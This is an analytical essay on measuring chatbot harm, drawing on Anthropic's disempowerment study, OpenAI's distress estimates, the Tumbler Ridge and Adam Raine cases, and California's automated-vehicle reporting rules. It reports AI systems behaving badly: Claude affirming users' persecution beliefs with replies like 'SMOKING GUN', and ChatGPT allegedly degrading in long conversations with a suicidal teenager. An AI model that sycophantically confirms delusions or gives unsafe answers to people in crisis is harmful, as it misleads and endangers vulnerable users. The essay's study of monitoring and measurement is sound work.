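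The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of the sample, so if programmers moved to another product, Claude's average would rise even though nobody's conversations had become riskier.

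### Seeing patterns without reading the conversations

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know what the risky conversations had in common, but reading them would have invaded people's privacy, so they used Clio, a method that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had developed at Anthropic. A model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. In the standard version, Clio drops any group that comes from too few accounts, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the correct categories with 94% accuracy.

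The summaries describe one group of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, in which Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Its replies included "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Conversations in this group typically ran to 30 or more exchanges. Across the groups, Claude rarely fabricated claims outright. More often, the user proposed a belief, Claude agreed, and the user built on that agreement.

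Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't be used to find a single extreme case, because it detects only patterns that many conversations share. It also provides no information about what people do after they close the app.

### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users outside the chat, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. They looked for signs of actual distortion only in conversations with moderate or severe potential. The last two columns convert their published percentages into approximate numbers.

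| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 7,200 | 720 | 10 to 1 |
| Values | 7,883 | 0 | – |
| Actions | 13,172 | 270 | 49 to 1 |

The distinction resembles the one between near-crashes and crashes, and the ratio for beliefs is close to the 11 near-crashes per crash in the 100-Car study. However, a reviewer can see on video that the cars in a near-crash didn't touch, but someone who reads a conversation in which Claude drafts a break-up message doesn't know whether the user sent it. The 13,172 conversations in the last row therefore include unknown numbers of near misses and actual harms, as well as many conversations in which harm was never likely.

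Sharma and colleagues say their counts of actual cases are probably a lower bound. They examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who came back the next day to say that the advice had gone badly. Their check on this part of the classifier was also limited. They adjusted its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of real examples, and they could not find any examples for values.

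The actual cases varied greatly in seriousness. People who had adopted false beliefs cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. Counting these cases equally is like counting crashes without separating scrapes from deaths.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The numbers in the third column are based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

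| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added up because the same person can appear in more than one. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The total for those two rows could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people were in both, to 2.4 million, if there was no overlap. For suicide, the message percentage also includes implicit signs, while the user percentage includes only explicit ones.

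These numbers are similar to Anthropic's, but they are measured per user rather than per conversation. If each conversation has a 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential to distort beliefs, a person who has ten conversations a week has about a 1 in 130 chance of at least one such conversation that week. A rate per user is therefore usually higher than a rate per conversation, even when the underlying risk is the same.

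More importantly, OpenAI's estimates describe the user's condition, not ChatGPT's reply, so someone who mentions suicidal plans is counted whether the answer is excellent or terrible. In driving, the figures are closer to a measure of exposure, such as how often a fleet's cars met a pedestrian in the road. The counterpart of a near miss would be a conversation in which a user was in danger and ChatGPT answered badly.

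OpenAI measured bad answers but published only how much they had declined. It estimated that a recent update to GPT-5 had reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% for psychosis and mania and about 80% for emotional reliance. It also estimated a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many bad answers remain. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers met the standard, up from 77%, but OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians judging whether answers were acceptable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

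OpenAI said its estimates of distress were initial and might change materially as its methods and users changed. Its page still showed the same figures in August 2026. That October, the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 0.05% of conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the results would be as follows.

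| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |

The classifier flags 0.145% of conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of its flags are false. A company that only wants a total can correct for this by subtracting the errors:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

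Here that is (0.145% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which gives back the 0.05%.

The formula requires a very precise false-alarm rate. Suppose the share of conversations that are dangerous stays at 0.05%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. The classifier now flags 0.165% of conversations, 14% more than before. A company that still subtracts 0.1% will calculate that 0.072% of conversations are dangerous and report a 44% increase, even though the only change is that the classifier wrongly flags one more of every 5,000 harmless conversations.

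Ordinary events could cause a change of that size. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. If layoffs led more people to ask Claude for help with their CVs, misuse could therefore have appeared to rise. The same classifiers missed many translations of sexually explicit text, which break Anthropic's rules. They found these errors by comparing the classifiers with a second model's scores. The two had a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations, but the comparison could not reveal mistakes that both models made.

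People would have to read about 380,000 harmless conversations to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value. Sharma and colleagues' human check covered 50 conversations. By the rule of three, a classifier that made no mistakes on 50 harmless conversations could wrongly flag up to 6% of harmless conversations in general.

The first stage reduces mistakes by removing most harmless conversations before Opus can misjudge them. Even so, Opus rated only about 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read as severe for beliefs, so if it gave that rating by mistake to 1% of them, mistakes would account for the whole count. That is unlikely, since the summaries describe conversations that few people would call harmless. But those summaries depend on descriptions that Opus wrote, and 50 labelled conversations are too few to show whether a tenth or half of the severe ratings are wrong.

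OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in a footnote, saying it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It gives neither its detection rate nor its false-positive rate, so outsiders can't correct its estimates. Counting by user can also magnify small errors. If one flagged message were enough to count someone, a false positive on one message in 100,000 would wrongly include about 0.1% of the people who send 100 messages a week, a larger share than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania.

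It takes less work to have people read some of the flagged conversations. In the worked example, reading a random 400 of the 1,450 flags would show that about 31% were correct, give or take five percentage points. The company could then estimate that the flags contained roughly 380 to 520 dangerous conversations. It would still know little about the 50 that the classifier missed, because they are among nearly a million unflagged conversations. But it would have a dependable minimum, which is more than either company has published. The obstacle is privacy, since reviewers would have to read some of the most personal conversations people have with a chatbot. For their human check, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had shared by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

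### A rise with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in the year of thumbs-rated conversations they had used for their comparison, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose most sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. They applied the same classifier to every month, so a change of method can't explain the rise.

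The sharp increase came shortly after Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were probably not the main cause, because the share climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out. Conversations on personal subjects also became more common, but that can explain at most part of the increase, because the share rose within those subjects too. Signs of vulnerability increased as well, perhaps because people had become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

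The increase could also come from a change in who clicks the feedback buttons. As models improve, fewer people have broken code to complain about, so other conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% to 84%. If that happened only because complaints about basic failures disappeared, every other kind of conversation's share would have grown by about 15%, which could explain a small increase but not a doubling.

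Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. A company could avoid much of the difficulty by rating a new random sample of all conversations every month and storing only the totals and a breakdown by subject. Whenever it changed the classifier, it would also need to test the new version on a fixed set of conversations with known labels, so that it didn't mistake the effect of the change for a trend in the conversations.

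### Whether the counts track harm

A good surrogate should have the same causes as the harm. Sharma and colleagues' ratings offer some evidence of this. Conversations in which users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it had more potential for distortion, and a larger share of that potential showed signs of having become actual. Guo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for crashes and near-crashes. Sharma and colleagues' evidence is weaker because one model, Opus, supplied every label from the same text. If Opus tends to rate emotional conversations as dangerous, it would give them higher ratings for vulnerability, potential and harm.

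The count should also rise and fall with actual harm, but the evidence for this is mixed. Conversations about society and culture had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment less often than those about relationships (about 5% against 8%), but they showed signs of actual disempowerment slightly more often (about 0.65% against 0.57%, on Anthropic's figures). A company that ranked these subjects by potential would put them in the wrong order. In the rated conversations, potential rose throughout the year, whereas signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell. These signs capture only the harm that users mention, so a flaw in either measure could explain the mismatch.

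Nobody appears to have tested whether reducing the number of conversations that could lead to harm reduces actual harm. OpenAI's update to GPT-5 was an opportunity to test this because it changed how ChatGPT answered people in distress. OpenAI reported how clinicians and automated graders scored the answers, but not what happened to the people who received them.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking labelled conversations to people's health. The researchers recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada, who donated their chat histories and answered a standard depression questionnaire. A model labelled the 187,093 conversations. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had more conversations about mental health than the other participants (5.7% against 3.1%) and sought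 support about twice as often. ChatGPT recommended professional help to both groups at almost the same rate.

Those differences between groups did little to identify individuals. The best model, based on the kinds of words people used, found 49% of those with at least moderate symptoms. Of the people it picked out, 34% had such symptoms, compared with 25% if people had been picked at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the method was too weak for screening.

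The study also can't show whether any conversation did harm. Each person answered the questionnaire once, about the previous two weeks, so those with worse symptoms may have been depressed before they started using ChatGPT. Depression is only one possible harm, and the questionnaire would not detect others, such as a false belief or a ruined friendship.

A stronger study would recruit donors in the same way, label their conversations, and question them again some months later about their health, relationships and beliefs. If severe potential to distort beliefs were as common in ChatGPT conversations as in Claude conversations, a collection the size of Sehgal and colleagues' would contain about 140 such conversations, perhaps from only a few dozen people. That is probably too few to measure rare harms such as suicide attempts, but it might be enough to learn whether people whose delusions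 a chatbot had confirmed still held them six months later, and what they had done in the meantime.

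## Flags on individual users: Tumbler Ridge and Adam Raine

A company can correct for mistakes when it uses flags to estimate how common a danger is, but if it acts on a mistaken flag about one person, it can send police to someone harmless or leave someone in danger without help. Flags reportedly came before deaths in two cases involving ChatGPT. OpenAI has confirmed the flag in the Tumbler Ridge case, and a lawsuit by Adam Raine's family alleges the flags in his.

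Five steps have to succeed for an alarming message to lead to prevention. Software has to detect the message. The company has to combine such signs over time, because one message seldom reveals much. Someone has to review the case. The company needs a rule for when to act, and then someone has to take effective action. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

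### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About 25 others were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

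Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, writes that some employees saw a potential for real violence and urged OpenAI to alert Canadian police. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit described by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, managers overruled reviewers who had recognised the danger. OpenAI's version, if complete, would instead mean that the reviewers correctly applied a rule that was too narrow. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because OpenAI has not published the conversations and, according to the province's attorney general, refused to give them to the government.

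The old rule, read literally, may have led to the right decision in June, because the attack came eight months later and so probably wasn't imminent then. A rule like this suits someone who is about to act, but it does little about someone who may become dangerous over several months. A company has to keep monitoring such a person, which is harder after a ban.

OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't describe what the account contained. Unless a company links a returning user's new account to the banned one, that user looks like a new customer.

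By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its threshold for referrals. Reviewers can now refer a user who may pose an imminent risk even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

That statement is weaker evidence for the new rule than it seems, because everyone applying the rule to this account now knows what happened. A better test would be to give the June file to reviewers who don't recognise it, mixed in with files on users who never hurt anyone. According to the letter, the work with outside experts dates from "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary mentions no such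 review.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have worked. The province argues in its filing that one call to the police could have prevented the tragedy. The best reason to think so is that police can combine a report with information OpenAI doesn't have, such as earlier contact with the person or weapons in the home. But police would still have needed grounds to act, and whatever they did would have had to remain effective for eight months.

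### What Canada and OpenAI have done since

In the February letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. The AI minister and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Altman agreed to apologise to the town. When Giansante wrote in May, OpenAI had not yet explained how it would meet its commitments, and Canada had no clear legal rule on when a chatbot company must call the police.

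In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and families, saying they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. On 21 September, the province announced its own suit in San Francisco, arguing that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account.

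According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI also plans to intervene earlier and automatically, for example by ending the chat, when someone fixates on seriously harming another person. These measures don't depend on a decision to call the police, so they could help with users who fall below the threshold for a police referral.

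### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The public knows about the flags in his case from their complaint, which *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes at length.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored over 50% confidence and 23 scored over 90%. The number of flagged messages per week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

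If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, at least about 100 of the flagged messages concerned self-harm. Even someone who distrusted each flag would have had good reason to look at the whole conversation. The complaint says OpenAI tracked the conversations in real time. This matters because scores calculated after Raine's death would show only what the company could have detected.

The detection system also allegedly failed on the last image he uploaded, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk although months of messages had made its meaning clear.

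The family argues that OpenAI could have acted on what it detected. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege in their complaint that the company had technology to stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

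*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI's published policy at the time of the lawsuit, offers some support for the claim that nobody was watching. It describes human review for users planning to harm others, but not for those at risk of harming themselves. OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Instead, it trained ChatGPT to respond with empathy and direct people to crisis lines.

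OpenAI acknowledged that this training could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The training would therefore have been least reliable for a user who talked for hours every day and so relied on it most. The company also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

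OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

Both points concern what caused his death, which is a harder question than whether the flags should have led to some action. If ChatGPT did direct him to help more than 100 times, the number could itself have been a warning, because someone who is still in danger after receiving the same advice dozens of times probably needs a different response.

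The Raine case has not reached trial. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

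The table sets out what happened at each step, using OpenAI's account for Tumbler Ridge except where marked.

| Step | Tumbler Ridge | Adam Raine, as the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Found the first account, missed the second | Flagged 377 messages, scored the last image at 0% |
| Adding up flags | Did not link the two accounts | A rising weekly count had no effect |
| Review | Staff reviewed the first account (the province alleges that they recommended a referral) | Nobody reviewed the messages |
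| Rule for acting | Required credible and imminent planning | No level of risk led OpenAI to step in |
| Action | A ban, but no call to the police | The conversations continued |

A better classifier might have caught the last image in the Raine case, but it would not have changed the June 2025 decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's staff had already read the messages by then.

### How a series of flags can reveal more than any one of them

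Suppose a company's reviewers see only messages that a classifier scores above 90%. Over a few months, a user could go from sending two messages a week that score 60% to sending 20, and reviewers would see none of them. Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch this user, but also everyone who sends a single ambiguous message.

A running total can separate the two. Factories use a method called a cumulative sum to detect a machine that is slowly drifting out of adjustment. Applied to flags, it could work like this:

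new total = old total + this week's flags − 5,

with the total reset to zero whenever it would be negative. The number 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The table applies the formula to an invented user whose flags rise about as much as those in the Raine complaint, though over a shorter time.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
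| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 38 |

If the company sends a case to a reviewer when the total reaches 10, the reviewer reads this user's conversations in week 6. A user with two or three flags every week would almost never reach a total of 10.

The allowance is hard to choose. A crime novelist with ten flags every week would reach 10 in the second week. The company could set each user's allowance from their own history, but then someone who was already in crisis when they opened the account would look normal. Part of any rise may come from heavier use, which the company could adjust for by dividing flags by the number of messages. But that could hide the change in a teenager who has begun to spend four hours a day confiding in a chatbot, for whom the heavier use may be part of the problem.

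OpenAI now tries to take account of patterns across a user's messages. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) notes that a message can seem harmless on its own but not alongside the rest of the conversation or earlier conversations. When software flags an account, trained staff look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

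The following month, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. It keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that on difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

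OpenAI again gave no starting rates, so these percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain. The company also tested how well ChatGPT responds, not whether staff find dangerous users sooner. The notes are probably tied to an account, in which case they wouldn't carry over if a banned user opened a new account.

### Whether to call the police sooner

A lower threshold would produce more warnings, some of which would matter. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today, says that a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents passed the messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked that she was safe and found she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded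 guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

OpenAI's report was useful in this case partly because police could check it against her saved messages, which showed that he was already pursuing her. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more cases where police have only what someone typed to a chatbot.

A case in Brazil is less clear. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The officer who read the Florida messages also noted that the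 replies were missing. Without them, police may be unable to tell whether a user was making a plan, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026. It reported 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. A looser rule that referred one user in 100,000 each quarter would produce 9,000 referrals. Very few people ever commit such attacks, so most of those referrals would probably concern people who would never have hurt anyone.

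Each referral also takes away some of the user's privacy, even if the police do nothing. When OpenAI first described its policy in 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked the company whether it scanned all conversations. It also questioned which country's police would receive a report, since a user in one country may have written something that is alarming or illegal only in another.

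The objection most relevant to safety is that people may stop confiding in chatbots. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, argues that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would hide the people who most need help. It compares this with the conflict between a therapist's duties to keep confidences and to warn a potential victim. The article doesn't measure how often users hold back. If many do, the number of flags could fall while the danger stays the same or grows, and the company might mistake the drop for progress.

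How low the threshold should be depends on what happens when a flag passes it. If *p* is the chance that a flagged user is really dangerous, acting does more good than harm when

*p* × benefit of acting on a dangerous user > (1 − *p*) × cost of acting on a harmless one.

If referring a dangerous user to police does 99 times as much good as referring a harmless user does harm, the company should refer anyone with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The estimate of that good has to account for the chance that police can do nothing, which raises the threshold. Gentler actions do less harm when they are mistaken, so a company can take them on weaker evidence.

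OpenAI has introduced one such action for adults who may harm themselves. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can choose a friend or relative in advance. If software flags a serious concern and human reviewers confirm it, OpenAI sends that person a short message suggesting that they check in, without sharing any of the conversation. The company tries to complete the review within an hour. Alerting a contact avoids sending police to someone in distress, but it helps only people who have signed up and have someone to name. Parents who have linked their accounts to their teenager's may receive a similar alert, an option OpenAI introduced in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died.

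Other companies face the same decision. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either.

### Known cases are chosen by their outcome

The public knows about the flag in Tumbler Ridge because eight people died. If the same user had written the same messages and then lost interest in violence, OpenAI would have banned the account, as it bans others, and nobody outside the company would have heard about it. The case shows that a flag can come before a killing, but not how often this happens.

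Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts in 2025 for messages as worrying as these, and one of the users went on to kill. Referring all 1,000 would have meant 999 reports about people who killed nobody. If it had banned only five such accounts, there would have been four such reports, and the argument for referral would be far stronger. The Tumbler Ridge case would look the same either way. Because the conversations are still secret, outsiders can't say what would count as a similar account.

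The Raine case has the same limitation. OpenAI estimates that a million or more users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Very few of them die that week. Some may have as many flagged messages as the complaint describes, but nobody has published how many do or what happened to them. A steep rise in flags might be a strong warning, or it might be common among people who recover.

Successful referrals are also a selected group. OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and Rijo found that it supported this claim with links to two news reports, one about the farmer in Brazil. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 200 referrals led to an arrest or a charge, or how many were mistaken. Even an arrest doesn't prove the person would have carried out the threat.

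Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving research by comparing crashes with ordinary driving. A chatbot company could similarly combine accounts flagged before known deaths or attacks with a random sample of other flagged accounts, then remove anything that reveals the outcome. Reviewers would rate all the accounts, and the company could check whether the ratings, or a rising number of flags, distinguished the two groups. It would need help from police and coroners, because a user who stops using the chatbot may have recovered, switched to another one or died.

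## What companies must report

Most of what outsiders know about these signals comes from lawsuits, leaks and figures that companies chose to publish. The law can also require companies to report. For years, the best-known figure that companies had to report on automated driving was California's count of disengagements.

Every company with a permit to test automated cars on California's roads had to report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles its cars had driven themselves and how many times the automation switched off or a safety driver stepped in (Claims Journal, 2020). Dividing the miles by the number of these disengagements gave miles per disengagement, the only standardised measure available to the US public. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had the highest figures, although the companies themselves doubted the measure's value.

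Under the old rule, a takeover counted as a disengagement if safe driving required it, and each company decided when it did. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and their test drivers each take over 100 times, 90 times as a precaution and ten times because the car was about to do something dangerous. If one company reports every takeover, it gets 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the other leaves out the precautions, it gets 10,000, even though its cars drove no better. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

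Counting takeovers could also discourage test drivers from stepping in, as RAND had recognised. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* summarises the same objection from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. At 12 m/s (27 mph), a car travels another 12 metres if the test driver waits one more second to see whether it will cope.

California DMV's April 2025 draft rules kept disengagement reports. After the industry objected, the DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because many takeovers were routine, and dropped them from the rules it adopted in April 2026. Carmakers' criticism of the public ranking based on these reports was sound, although they had an obvious interest in ending it.

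### The new reports

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new measures to replace disengagements. How often a company must report them depends on whether its cars are in testing or commercial use.

| Event | What triggers a report | In testing | In commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the automation driving reliably | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a person to take over |
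| Immobilisation | A driverless car gets stuck and needs human help to move | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | The car brakes beyond a set threshold | Monthly | No regular report |

The testing rules that the California DMV adopted require a company to report a system failure even if its simulations predict that no harm would have followed. The company must give the time, place and cause in language that a non-technical person can understand.

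The new definition excludes routine takeovers, which is an improvement, but companies can still differ on what counts as a failure. If a test driver brakes because the car doesn't seem to have noticed a cyclist, one company could call this a software fault and another a careful driver's precaution.

Immobilisations are easier to recognise. The company must report how long the car was stuck, what people did to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other. A stuck car can do harm by delaying an ambulance. But stopping is sometimes the safest thing a car can do when its software can't handle a situation, so a company under pressure to reduce the number of immobilisations might program its cars to keep moving when they should stop.

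None of these reports would capture a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus smoothly, as Waymo's cars did in Austin. In California, such a violation can still be reported if a police officer sees it. Since July 2026, officers there have been able to issue a notice to the company when an automated car breaks a traffic law, even if nobody was hurt. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

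### When a hard stop counts

A test car's braking is reportable if it meets all of these conditions:

- it takes at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph) off the car's speed
- the deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second
- the car is driving itself on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The California DMV first proposed a threshold of 0.5 g, with a drop of 7 mph within one second. Half a g is 4.9 m/s², so the required deceleration hardly changed. The important changes were the half-second minimum and the restriction to faster roads. The DMV explained that the first version could have covered harmless manoeuvres, including prompt and appropriate reactions, and misled the public about safety. It limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there.

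That reasoning treats hard braking mainly as a hazard to the driver behind, and is much less suited to finding near misses with pedestrians, many of which happen on slower streets. In the earlier example, a car recognises a pedestrian 1.5 seconds late and has to brake at 4 m/s², which is below the threshold. Waymo's car in Santa Monica lost about 11 mph before it hit the girl, probably braking hard enough to qualify, but the speed limit was 25 mph. If a test car braked the same way on the same street and narrowly missed a child, the company would have no braking event to report.

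The department also dropped most of the requirements to report causes from its final rules. Its draft would have required companies to describe everything that contributed to each braking event and what they had done about it. The department accepted that this was too burdensome because people would have had to review every case.

California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the time, the place, the vehicle, the type of object, its distance and closing speed, the speed lost and the hardest braking. Companies can enter "no recognized object" as the type, which should help identify some unnecessary stops. But if the software misclassifies a plastic bag as a child, the company reports the software's classification. The form doesn't record when the object first became visible, so the department can't tell a late reaction from a prompt one. It also doesn't record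 the software version, although the department can ask for that when it investigates an incident.

Distance and closing speed are more useful, because they give the time-to-collision (TTC) when braking began. The department could use TTC to identify the closest encounters, but only among those where the car braked hard enough to be in the data.

### Miles, missing fleets and secrecy

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2025) urged the department to use incident rates per mile, with defined risk thresholds and enforceable standards. Companies must now report mileage, which is a clear improvement, but the braking rule doesn't define what rate is too high.

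The mileage and braking figures also cover different roads. Companies report the miles each test car drove itself on all public roads, but report braking only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and have one reportable stop for every 1,000 miles on these faster roads. If the first does 80% of its driving there and the second 20%, the first will report 80 stops and the second 20. The first company will then have four times as many stops per total mile, although both companies' cars brake equally often on faster roads.

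The reporting gap is larger for commercial fleets. The deployment rules California DMV adopted require quarterly reports of immobilisations, mileage and some system failures, but no regular reports of hard braking. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires a company applying for its first commercial permit to submit the previous 12 months of braking events. After that, the state stops receiving this data routinely, just as the fleet starts to drive enough miles to make the rates informative.

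The trade group had asked for narrower braking triggers, quarterly deadlines and time to build automatic reporting. California DMV agreed to quarterly reports for commercial fleets but kept monthly ones for testing, to spot safety problems promptly. Monthly braking reports are due by the 30th of the following month. The department also gave companies 120 days to prepare for the new testing reports. Counted from the rules' adoption on 28 April, that period ended in late August 2026.

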